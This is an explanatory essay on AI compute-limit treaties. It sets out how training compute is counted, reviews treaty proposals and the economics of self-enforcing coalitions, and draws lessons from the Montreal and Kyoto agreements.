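# Should a small coalition sign frontier AI compute limits before a wider treaty? What partial climate agreements suggest

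## What a compute limit is and who could sign one

A compute limit is a cap on the computing power used to build artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed such caps as the core of an international agreement. They argue that more computing power has tended to produce more capable AI systems, that more capable systems can do more harm, and that building the strongest ones requires vast numbers of specialised chips. No state has yet signed a binding limit.

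A small coalition could bind itself to a compute limit before any wider treaty exists, or it could wait until every state able to train the most capable systems is ready to sign. Climate negotiators have faced much the same choice for more than thirty years. Since the early 1990s, economists have also had a theory that predicts which countries will join and stay in an environmental agreement that nobody can force on them. It is hard to say how far that theory and the climate record apply to AI, partly because "a compute limit" can mean at least three different things.

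### How to count compute

A current AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set the parameters in a training run. For weeks or months, thousands of chips process text, code and images, and software adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. The size of a run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) the chips carry out, each one an addition or a multiplication.

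For a language model, two figures are enough for a fair estimate. Text goes into the model in fragments called tokens, most of them a word or part of a word. Sending one token through the model takes about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. That makes six per parameter per token, the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a nonprofit that tracks AI development. The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its guidelines for AI providers:

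compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, and Epoch AI's rule counts only the ones in use. So:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is nearly a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and it is an underestimate because it leaves out the later stages of training. Multiplying by all 1.6 trillion parameters instead would give a figure more than thirty times larger. A treaty therefore needs to specify how to count compute as well as the limit itself. Even then, the count may be imprecise. The European Commission, for example, accepts any estimate that is accurate to within 30%.

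Inspectors could also calculate a run's compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time in use, the chips' peak speed, and the fraction of that speed the run achieved. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100 chip, which peaks at 989 trillion operations a second. The largest known data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% of peak speed, it would complete DeepSeek's 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations in under five hours. No real run divides so neatly across so many chips, but a run of that size now needs only a small share of the biggest sites' capacity.

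### Three things a limit can cap

The most familiar kind of limit applies to a single training run. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes two precedents. The European Union's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing "systemic risk", and the Biden administration's 2023 executive order imposed reporting duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Both allowed developers to exceed the threshold but imposed duties on those that did. A treaty could instead prohibit training runs above such a threshold.

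Such a ceiling would not restrict most of a developer's research. The run that produces a released model comes after a long series of experiments, failed attempts and data generation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and 12% and 23% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. Final runs may account for a larger share of actual operations than of spending, because experiments use chips less efficiently. The estimates also cover only three companies. Still, a signatory could run thousands of small experiments under the ceiling, learn to get more out of each operation, and then train a much better model exactly at the ceiling. The European Commission's counting rules would not capture this research, because they let providers leave out exploratory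 work that only teaches the researchers something.

A second kind of limit caps the share of a developer's compute that may go into making AI more capable. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes such a limit among its proposals for American law. Each company would use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable.

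OpenAI is a useful test case. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025 and that about half of its compute that year went to research and training. A 5% share would have been about 87,000 H100 equivalents, less than the company's whole fleet two years earlier. But a cap on shares does not limit the total, and OpenAI's total has been quadrupling every year. At that pace, the permitted 5% would provide as much compute as research and training used before the cap in about twenty months. AI Futures Project would adjust the shares as measured capabilities rise, which helps, but the parties would also have to agree on how to measure capability.

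The third kind of limit caps the total number of chips a party may hold or the total power its data centres may draw. The closest proposal in current politics is a domestic moratorium on AI data centres, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed in the US Congress. Its critics include people who want the government to prepare for faster AI progress. *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, lists broad bans on new data centres among the poorly reasoned measures that a political backlash might produce.

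A stock cap is attractive because stocks change slowly. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and OpenAI's whole fleet drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. But a stock cap doesn't limit how the chips are used. OpenAI could roughly double its research compute without buying anything if it stopped serving customers.

The cap also has to apply to the right party. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Epoch AI estimates that all the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A stock cap on those developers alone would leave most of the world's chips available to others.

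### Free riding, and treaties without a court

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be shut out of it and one person's enjoyment takes nothing from another's. A stable climate is the standard example. Cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions in Denmark helps Brazil as much as cutting a tonne in Brazil would, and Brazil benefits whether or not it helped pay for the cut.

Suppose each of ten identical countries can cut emissions at a cost of 4 to itself and a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. If all ten cut, each gains 10 at a cost of 4, which leaves it 6 ahead. If one country free rides, benefiting from the other nine countries' cuts without making its own, it gains 9 at no cost. Every country has this same incentive, and if all of them act on it, nobody cuts and each ends up with zero.

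Within a country the usual remedy is a law backed by courts and police, but there is no equivalent between countries. A treaty binds only the states that have accepted it, and most treaties let their members leave. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have consented to its jurisdiction. If the loser ignores the judgment, the winner can turn to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China, the two states whose companies matter most to a compute limit, each hold a veto.

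So a treaty among sovereign states has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must prefer to keep it, given what the others would do if it left or cheated. In the ten-country example, a country that expects its departure to make four others give up their cuts would save 4 by leaving but lose 5, so it stays. It is unclear whether the four would really do that, since giving up their cuts may hurt them too. Economists have turned this question into a formal test of whether a coalition is stable.

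Restraint in AI works partly the same way. If the danger is a system that escapes human control, any developer that holds back makes everyone safer, including states and companies that have signed nothing.

### States and companies as signatories

Two kinds of party could sign a compute limit. The first is frontier developers, the companies able to train the most capable models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that international rules would need to cover five to ten of them, because frontier training requires huge, visible and expensive infrastructure and chips from a very concentrated supply chain. He reported that the goods on nuclear export control lists have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. He assumed that capability would continue to depend on scale, and conceded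 that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken his argument.

A state that signs promises to control what its companies do, and it needs domestic law to keep that promise. Belfield suggests advance notice of large runs, audits of data centres, and a rule barring companies that refuse oversight from accumulating large numbers of advanced chips. The United States alone could bind all five developers whose compute Epoch AI estimates (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI), because they all belong to American companies. Binding DeepSeek, which by its own account trails the frontier by only three to six months, would require China to sign too.

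A company that signs can bind only itself. Its promise may be firmer than a state's in one respect, because courts enforce contracts between companies, at least where competition law permits the contract. But each company has rivals that have promised nothing. After employees of the leading laboratories called in July 2026 for tools to slow AI development, Fortune (2026) reported that experts think no single company can credibly slow down on its own.

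### From the draft treaty of 2023 to the conditional treaty of 2025

In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil turned the idea of an international compute cap into a draft "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence". Developers would have to follow safety rules for AI systems above 10²¹ FLOP, and states would prohibit the development, possession and use of any system above 10²⁴ FLOP, civilian or military. The ban would have covered systems that already existed. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the proposed ceiling. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the thresholds, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability.

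Two of the draft's final clauses matter for an early coalition. The treaty would enter into force sixty days after the second ratification. Any two states could bring it into force, so it could take effect between two countries with no AI industry and limit nothing. A member could also withdraw on six months' notice by declaring that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. At recent growth rates, frontier training runs would more than double in size in that time.

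Scholefield and colleagues reviewed other proposals of the period, which set thresholds anywhere from 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and then proposed their own treaty in 2025. They call it conditional because a large run would not be illegal in itself. Once a model crossed a compute threshold, government AI safety institutes would audit it at intervals during its development. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to ensure that development was paused. Scholefield and colleagues leave the threshold for the institutes to set. They are firmer about membership than the 2023 draft, saying the treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

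The conditional version requires less of its members on the day they sign, which should make signing easier. It also postpones the hardest decision until an institute would have to tell its own government to stop a leading company. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that tests of AI models cannot yet certify that a system is safe.

### Three ways to begin

A few parties could sign first and accept a binding limit while outsiders remained free, in the hope that the outsiders would follow. The first signers could be a group of allies, several companies, or two rivals. MIRI's draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* builds its coalition around two rivals, the United States and China.

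Another option is for everyone to negotiate together, with no limit on anyone until the wider treaty is ready. No member would then have to hold back while a capable rival carries on, but limits would take longer to arrive. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend held, training runs would use 125 times as much compute after three years of talks as they did at the start.

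The remaining option is for nobody to sign until the parties can verify each other's compliance, which appeals to governments that do not trust one another. Some of the tools already exist, including satellite images, customs records and inspections. But Scholefield and colleagues note that tracking devices built into chips need more research and might mean refitting or retiring hardware already in use. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of two and a half each year, and every chip that ships without such a device adds to the stock that the parties to a later treaty would have to find.

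## The stability test and the coalition of three

A pact among a few early signers could fall short because a member might do better by leaving, or because outsiders might never see a reason to join. Economists check for both problems with a test from the study of cartels, groups of firms that agree to sell less so that the price rises. A firm outside the cartel gets the higher price without limiting its sales, so it earns more than the members do. The economist George Stigler wrote in 1950 that the promoter of a merger could expect from other firms "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

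The formal test comes from d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*. Let in(k) be what each member earns when the cartel has k members, and out(k) what each outsider earns. The cartel is internally stable if no member gains by leaving:

in(k) ≥ out(k − 1)

It is externally stable if no outsider gains by joining:

out(k) ≥ in(k + 1)

A firm that leaves a cartel of k earns out(k − 1), which is less than the out(k) that outsiders earn now, because its departure weakens the cartel and lowers the price. d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that at least one stable cartel always exists when the number of identical firms is finite. With a continuum of tiny firms, no cartel is stable because no single departure changes the price. In their worked example, only a cartel of three was stable, however many more firms the industry had.

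Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, and Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, applied the test to treaties, with countries in place of firms and emission cuts in place of limits on sales.

Under the second condition, no outsider gains by joining. A coalition that meets this condition may last, but it will not grow into a wider treaty unless something else changes.

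### Why the coalition stops at three

Barrett set out a simple version of the argument in a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), *The economics of international agreements* (1995). Suppose N identical countries share a pollution problem. Each chooses its abatement q, the amount by which it cuts its own emissions, and Q is the total for all of them. Each country's payoff is

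bQ − cq²/2

Each unit of abatement is worth b to every country, whichever country makes it. Only the country that abates bears the cost, which rises with each unit. A country that has abated q units pays cq for the next one, its marginal cost.

An outsider abates until the cost of the next unit, cq, equals the benefit b that the outsider gets from it, so it abates b/c. The k members of a coalition decide together and count the benefit to all k of them, so each abates until cq = kb. Each member therefore abates kb/c, which is k times as much as an outsider.

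Now let one member leave. Its abatement drops from kb/c to b/c, and its cost drops from k²b²/2c to b²/2c. It saves

(k² − 1)/2 × b²/c

But there is less abatement to enjoy. The leaver's own contribution has shrunk by (k − 1)b/c. Each of the k − 1 remaining members has one country fewer to care about and abates b/c less, which removes another (k − 1)b/c. Every lost unit was worth b to the leaver, so it loses

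2(k − 1) × b²/c

Staying pays only if the saving is no bigger than the loss, that is, if (k² − 1)/2 ≤ 2(k − 1). Rearranging gives

k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0

The left side is (k − 1)(k − 3), so the condition holds only for k from 1 to 3. At most three countries stay. In units of b²/c, a leaver's accounts look like this:

| Members before the departure | Leaver saves | Leaver loses | Net gain from leaving |
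|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 49.5 | 18 | 31.5 |

The third member is indifferent between staying and leaving. A coalition of two is therefore also stable, since a third country would gain nothing by joining. Barrett gets three by assuming that an indifferent country joins.

A larger coalition fails because each member abates more. The saving from leaving grows with the square of the membership, since a member that leaves avoids its most expensive units of abatement. The loss grows only in proportion to the membership, since each remaining member reduces its abatement by b/c whatever the coalition's size. The values of b and c don't affect the comparison. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) explains that a higher benefit raises the cost and the value of belonging by the same factor.

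Barrett's FAO report includes an example with ten countries, b = 10 and c = 0.25. With no treaty, each country earns 3,800. The third member of a coalition earns 4,600 whether it stays or leaves. A fourth would earn 5,600 inside and 6,200 outside, so it stays out. The three signatories raise the world's total from 38,000 to 57,200. Full cooperation would raise it to 200,000, so they secure 12% of the possible gain.

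That share depends heavily on the number of countries, N. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, give it as 12(N − 2)/[N(N − 1)²]. A coalition of three secures about 0.03% of the possible gain when there are 190 countries but would secure 45% with five players, which is one reason the small number of frontier developers matters so much.

The model does not determine which three countries sign. Outsiders earn 6,200 and members earn 4,600, so every country would prefer to be among the seven that stay out. Barrett concedes that it is not obvious how the coalition would arise. Differences between countries make this easier, because some have more to gain from joining. Carraro and Siniscalco found that members could also use the gains from cooperation to pay others to join, but only if some countries commit to the coalition in a way the basic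 test does not allow. Karp and Simon report that laboratory experiments with the simplest game have found moderate support for the prediction that few will join.

### Large coalitions form where there is little to gain

The size of a stable coalition depends on the payoffs. In the earlier free-riding example, where each of ten countries can make a cut that costs it 4 and brings 1 to every country, the stable size is four rather than three. If three countries cut together, each would bear a cost of 4 to gain 3, so they do nothing. Four break even, and economists usually assume that a coalition that breaks even goes ahead. Five would each gain more than they lose, but any one of them could do better by leaving, because the other four would still cut.

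In this example, which Karp and Simon take from Barrett's later work, the stable number is always the cost of a cut divided by its benefit to one country, rounded up. That has an odd consequence:

| Cost of a cut | Countries that sign | Total gain | Gain if all ten signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 80 |
| 4 | 4 | 24 | 60 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

Nearly every country signs when emissions cuts are so expensive that they are hardly worth making. If a new technology makes cuts cheap, cooperation becomes far more valuable, but the coalition shrinks to two.

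Barrett's 1994 article reaches a similar conclusion under the more realistic assumption that each further unit of abatement is worth less than the last. The stable coalition can then be almost any size, depending on the costs and benefits. But when many countries share the problem, most of them sign only if full cooperation would be little better than each country acting alone.

In the 1994 model, the members also move first, announcing their abatement before the outsiders respond. With the simple payoff bQ − cq²/2, the order would not matter, because an outsider abates b/c whatever the others do. With diminishing marginal benefits, outsiders abate less when members abate more. This is a form of leakage, and members who move first can take advantage of it.

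Osmani and Tol (2006), in *The case of two self-enforcing international agreements for environmental protection*, worked through Barrett's model for ten countries. With no treaty, each country abates 8.6 units. If two form a coalition and move first, they abate only 3.3 units each, because they know the eight outsiders will make up most of the difference. The outsiders increase their abatement to 9.7 units each, but total abatement still falls from 85.7 to 83.9, leaving the environment slightly worse off than with no coalition.

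Membership of such a coalition is attractive, so countries keep joining until it has five members. Each member then abates 9.7 units and each outsider 7.7. Half of the ten countries have signed, but the total payoff has risen only from 7,255 to 7,279. Even if all ten signed, it would reach 7,377, less than 2% above the result with no treaty.

Newer work still doesn't support the idea that moving first gives a coalition much leverage. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, in *Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first*, model countries that choose their emissions and clean-up efforts separately. Large coalitions can form when cleaning up is cheap, but then countries would do nearly as much without a treaty. When cleaning up is expensive and the damage is severe, a large stable coalition would have to push net emissions below zero, which the model doesn't allow.

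### Punishments that survive renegotiation

A treaty usually runs for years, so a country that breaks it faces consequences in later years. Barrett's second model therefore repeats the game indefinitely. Suppose all ten countries in the FAO example cooperate fully, earn 20,000 a year each, and agree to end cooperation for good if anyone cheats. A country that goes back to abating only for itself while the other nine still cooperate earns 36,200 that year, 16,200 more than before. From then on it earns 3,800 a year, 16,200 less than under full cooperation.

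The threat works as long as countries value next year's earnings at least half as much as this year's. Barrett's FAO report shows that this holds for any number of countries, so a treaty among all of them looks easy to sustain.

Barrett rejects this result because the punishment hurts the punishers as much as the cheat. Each of the nine honest countries would also lose 16,200 a year forever. All ten would soon want to resume cooperation, and a country considering cheating would expect them to. A punishment deters only if the punishers would carry it out. Barrett therefore requires it to be renegotiation-proof, which means that the cheat must do no better than under the agreement, and the others must do at least as well while punishing as they would by forgiving.

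That second requirement limits how harsh a punishment can be, and therefore how many countries can sustain full cooperation. Barrett calculated the maximum number of countries for a case with diminishing benefits and a constant cost per unit of abatement. Here too, larger agreements went with smaller gains. At a cost of 0.99, up to 67 countries could cooperate fully. At 0.65, the number rose to 102, but the gain from cooperating, for a given number of countries, was less than half as large.

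Repetition still helps a great deal, since the one-off test allows no coalition with the same payoffs. The number of countries that can sustain full cooperation also depends on the problem. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) found that three countries are too many for some problems, while even 200 can sustain full cooperation on others.

Barrett is pessimistic mainly about problems that many countries share. The FAO report concludes that when only a few countries are involved, a self-enforcing agreement can hold and may raise total well-being considerably. That is encouraging for a compute limit, but Osmani and Tol point out that Barrett's 1994 model relies on a large assumption, that every country can see the others' abatement instantly and at no cost.

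### What the others do when one leaves

Real agreements often have far more than three members. Harstad reports that economists call this mismatch the "Paradox of International Agreements". Several economists have tried to resolve it by changing the assumption about what happens after a country leaves. In the basic test, the remaining members stay together and relax their commitments a little. A harsher response would make leaving less attractive, but only if the remaining members would actually carry it out.

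Chander and Tulkens (1994), in *The Core of an Economy With Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, assume a harsher response. If a group of countries breaks away, the others abandon cooperation and each act alone. The paper uses an older idea from game theory, the core, which contains the agreements that no group of countries could do better by leaving. Under the assumed response, it shows that a treaty among all countries can be stable, with payments between countries where their costs and benefits differ.

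In the ten-country example, a leaver's payoff would drop from 20,000 to 3,800 if the other nine dissolved the coalition, so nobody would leave. Under Barrett's assumption that the other nine stay together, the leaver's payoff would rise to 32,600. The disagreement is entirely about what those nine would do. Each of them would get 16,600 if they stayed together and 3,800 if they dissolved the coalition, so each would lose 12,800 by carrying out the threat.

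For this reason, Barrett objected that the threat is not credible. Chander and Tulkens (2006) replied in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements* that the threat is rational for countries that look ahead. On their account, a country considering leaving foresees the collapse and stays, so the others never have to carry out the threat. They accept that the others might let a minor country go, but argue that tolerating an important country's departure makes free riding legitimate.

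This explains why the nine would want to make the threat, but not why they would carry it out if a country defied it. Barrett's objection to permanent punishment applies here too. Tulkens (2014), in *Internal vs. core coalitional stability in the environmental externality game*, later argued that the two notions of stability are compatible and that the core exists in a wider range of cases. Even if that is right, it doesn't make dissolution any more likely.

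A treaty can make the threat partly automatic with a minimum participation rule, under which the treaty binds nobody until a stated number of parties has joined. If that number is ten and one of ten countries refuses, the treaty does not bind the other nine. But the nine could still sign a new treaty among themselves, and the difference between 16,600 and 3,800 would give them good reason to.

A less drastic response is to wait. In Kováč and Schmidt (2019), *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model*, countries that fail to agree this year can try again next year, but a long-term treaty is final once signed. If one of the ten countries stays away, the other nine can sign without it and earn 16,600 a year permanently, or they can wait, earning 3,800 this year and 20,000 a year afterwards if the tenth joins. Waiting is better if they value next year's earnings at 79% or more of this year's,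 which does not require unusual patience. If they wait, the absentee loses a year of cooperation and gains nothing by staying away.

This threat is much easier to believe, because waiting is in the nine's own interest. But it depends on the nine having no better option during that year. If they could sign a one-year agreement, they would earn 16,600 instead of 3,800, and the absentee would earn 32,600 by free riding. Harstad notes that the large coalitions depend on ruling out such short agreements, and Kováč and Schmidt acknowledge that models of this kind are sensitive to small changes in how countries negotiate.

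### Countries that look several moves ahead

If one of the ten countries left, the remaining nine would not be stable either, so a country that looks ahead would consider where the departures would stop. Economists call a coalition farsightedly stable if no member would gain by leaving after allowing for the departures that would follow. Osmani and Tol trace the idea to Chwe's 1994 work.

Harstad explains which coalitions are stable when countries can leave but cannot rejoin. A coalition of three is stable, as before. A coalition of four is not, because a member that leaves raises its earnings from 5,600 to 6,200 while the other three stay. A coalition of five is stable because a coalition of four is not. Each of the five members earns 7,000. If one left, another would follow, and the first to leave would earn only 6,200 outside the remaining coalition of three.

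Coalitions of six and seven fail in the same way as four, because departures would stop at five and a country that left would gain. A coalition of eight is stable. Harstad gives the next stable sizes as 13 and 20, based on a model that Ray and Vohra published in 2001. With ten countries, as many as eight could sign, and they would secure 76% of the possible gain instead of 12%. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2015), in *International environmental agreements*, allowed whole groups to leave together and also found that stable agreements can be much larger than in some earlier models.

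Farsightedness is more believable than the threat to dissolve, because every country in the chain acts in its own interest and none has to accept a loss to punish another. When one of five leaves, the next leaves too because it gains 600 by doing so.

The argument does require governments to work out the chain correctly and trust each other to have done the same. The chain also has to run quickly. If the second departure takes ten years, the first country to leave can free ride for ten years before it faces any consequence. *Dynamic Effects on the Stability of International Environmental Agreements* (de Zeeuw, 2008) finds that large farsighted coalitions can survive in a game that simply repeats, but that only small ones last when the underlying situation changes over time, for example as pollution accumulates.

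### How much depends on the shape of the cost curve

Karp and Simon keep the rules of the basic test but question the payoff functions used in it. There was already reason for doubt, because the size of the stable coalition varied across the four payoff functions Barrett tried in the FAO report. The coalition had three members with one function, two with another, none with a third, and anything from none to all with the fourth.

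Karp and Simon split a newcomer's decision into two steps. First, the newcomer raises its abatement to the level of the existing members, at a net loss to itself. Then all the members, including the newcomer, raise their abatement a little further because the coalition has grown by one, which gives the newcomer a net gain. For the kth member in the standard model, the loss is (k − 2)²/2 and the gain is 1/2, again in units of b²/c. The two are equal at k = 3, and the loss is larger for higher k.

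The result depends on how the marginal cost rises. In the standard model, it rises in a straight line. If it rises ever more steeply, Karp and Simon prove that no more than two countries stay. But if it flattens out at the right point, the second step becomes much larger, and a coalition of any size can be stable. The other members then do much more when a country joins and much less when one leaves. Their threat to do less is credible because the extra effort is no longer worthwhile for them in a smaller coalition.

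Cost curves like this are plausible. Karp and Simon describe countries that can replace coal with gas, or go further and replace it with solar power. A small coalition finds only gas worthwhile, and a larger one switches to solar. If the coalition would choose gas instead of solar without a particular country, that country has a strong reason to stay. Economic theory gives no reason to rule out such curves, so Karp and Simon are right that economists had mistaken a feature of their own examples for a general law.

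Real costs may not have the right shape. In Karp and Simon's construction, the marginal cost curve has to bend sharply at the level of abatement that a coalition one member smaller would choose. For four countries to stay, marginal cost must rise a quarter as fast beyond the bend as before it, and for ten, one sixty-fourth as fast. In the gas and solar example, a small change in costs can make the large coalition unstable. The coalition of three remains stable even when a larger one is too, so countries whose costs would support a treaty among all of them could still get stuck at three.

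## How the Montreal, Kyoto and Paris agreements fared

The basic stability test predicts coalitions of two or three countries. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has 198 parties. The two main treaties limiting greenhouse gases, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015, have nearly as many. The large memberships of Kyoto and Paris are weaker evidence against the prediction than they look, because most of Kyoto's parties never accepted a limit on their emissions and every party to Paris chooses its own. Only Montreal brought nearly every country under deep cuts, and it is still hard to say why its membership grew.

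### Montreal started with modest cuts

For much of the twentieth century, manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays and make foam. These chemicals drift into the upper atmosphere and break down ozone, which blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light. Governments negotiated limits on CFCs through the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). According to *The 1990s*, an article in the trade paper ACHR News, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. They included the United States, Japan and the largest economies of Western Europe. The protocol stayed open for signature until September 1988, and the total rose to 46.

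UNEP's *Article 16* required ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances before the Montreal Protocol could take effect. The parties met both conditions in time for the earliest permitted date, 1 January 1989, so the treaty began with a small coalition that already accounted for most of that consumption.

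The Montreal Protocol's original commitments were fairly modest. The original text, which the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office published as *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required each party to hold its consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay each step by ten years, as long as they stayed below that amount.

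The text also made the limits easy to tighten. If the parties could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the parties' total consumption of the listed chemicals could order deeper cuts that bound every party, including those that had voted against them. The parties soon used this power, agreeing in London in 1990 to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000 and in Copenhagen in 1992 to bring the date forward to 1996.

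Membership of the Montreal Protocol grew as its limits tightened. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. An encyclopedia article, *Montreal Protocol*, lists 184 ratifications by 2003. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined, and no country has left.

### Why the others joined Montreal

One explanation is that the treaty penalized countries for staying out. Parties had to ban imports of CFCs from outsiders within a year of the treaty's entry into force. They would later have to ban imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and possibly products made with them. From 1993, a party that sold CFCs to an outsider also had to count them against its own consumption limit.

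The import bans penalized free riding rather than non-membership. A state outside the treaty could avoid them if the parties found that it was meeting the treaty's limits and it had supplied the data to prove it.

Threats to restrict trade often fail because a trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that the Montreal Protocol's threat was credible because of leakage. If members cut production and the factories moved abroad, members would bear the cost without protecting the ozone layer, so they had their own reason to block imports from non-members. When Russia later threatened to break its commitments, the other parties hinted that they would restrict its trade, and Barrett reports that the threat worked.

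The second explanation is payment. In the 1987 text, the parties promised only to help arrange aid for developing countries. In 1990, they set up a Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poorer countries' costs of replacing the chemicals. China and India, which had refused to join on the original terms, both joined within two years of that agreement.

Barrett adds that payment still left a free-rider problem. Rich countries now had to be persuaded to pay for cuts elsewhere rather than to make cuts themselves, and the promise to pay also needed enforcing. He also thinks the payments made the trade penalty fairer, since some countries that damaged the ozone layer had little interest in protecting it.

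The dates fit both explanations. The import ban was due by January 1990, and the parties agreed on the fund that June. A government that joined in 1991 or 1992 could have been responding to either or both. Even the Russian case is mixed, because foreign donors paid to close Russian CFC plants. Barrett also points out that a trade penalty that works never has to be used. Its influence is hard to measure, because an unnecessary penalty would also go unused.

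The other two explanations, low cost and self-interest, concern the countries that started the treaty. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and were best placed to make the substitutes. In March 1988, nine months before the treaty took effect, DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. A ban would cost such a company some existing sales but create a market for more expensive substitutes.

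For the United States, the balance of costs and benefits was even more favourable. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths. If the United States made the same cuts alone, it would still gain about $1.4 trillion. Estimates that put a money value on deaths many decades away are very uncertain, but the United States would have had reason to act alone even if these had overstated the benefits by a factor of fifty.

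Self-interest and low cost therefore best explain the early coalition, but they do less to explain why the rest of the world followed. A poor country with few refrigerators had less to gain from making its own cuts and could free ride on everyone else's. The penalty and the fund probably mattered more for those countries, though nobody can say with confidence how much of the coalition's growth each one caused.

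### How much ozone the treaty saved

It is also hard to say how much of the fall in CFCs would have happened without the treaty. In 2009, a team led by Paul Newman of NASA modelled a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. In that model, two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. The result is a good measure of the danger, but it overstates the treaty's effect because it assumes that no country would have acted without one. The United States had banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978, and the protocol's preamble mentions measures that governments had already taken.

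The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler took nearly the opposite view in 1997. They found that the pattern of cuts between 1986 and 1989, before the treaty required any, was consistent with what each country would have done voluntarily. In their view, the early treaty largely recorded cuts that governments already wanted to make.

This evidence covers only the first few years, so it does not explain the complete phase-out that followed or the cuts in countries that the Multilateral Fund paid. The Montreal Protocol's effect was probably small at first and much larger later, when it reached countries with less reason to act alone.

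### Kyoto's binding group shrank

Kyoto also began with the rich countries. Industrialised countries agreed to bring their greenhouse gas emissions about 5% below the 1990 level, on average, from 2008 to 2012. Developing countries accepted no limits. Far more governments signed in the first two years than ratified. Barrett counted 84 signatories and 22 parties in January 2000.

The United States, the largest emitter at the time, never joined the Kyoto Protocol. In July 1997, five months before negotiators finished it, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any deal that would exempt developing countries or seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton signed the protocol in 1998, but his successor, George W. Bush, rejected it, as Carbon Brief recounts in *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2019) contrasts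 Bush's complaint about economic harm with Ronald Reagan's warm welcome for the Montreal Protocol, which the Senate approved unanimously.

The two presidents faced very different costs and benefits. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated around 2000 that Kyoto would cost the United States about $325 billion and bring it about $12 billion in benefits. A country in that position has little reason to join, however much the world as a whole might gain. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, judged that the total benefits of the cuts should exceed their costs if countries made them as cheaply as possible, but warned that they might not.

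The American refusal to ratify Kyoto nearly kept it from taking effect. The treaty needed ratification by 55 parties, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36% and Russia for about 17%. The other industrialised countries accounted for only about 47%, so without the United States, the treaty could not take effect unless Russia ratified it.

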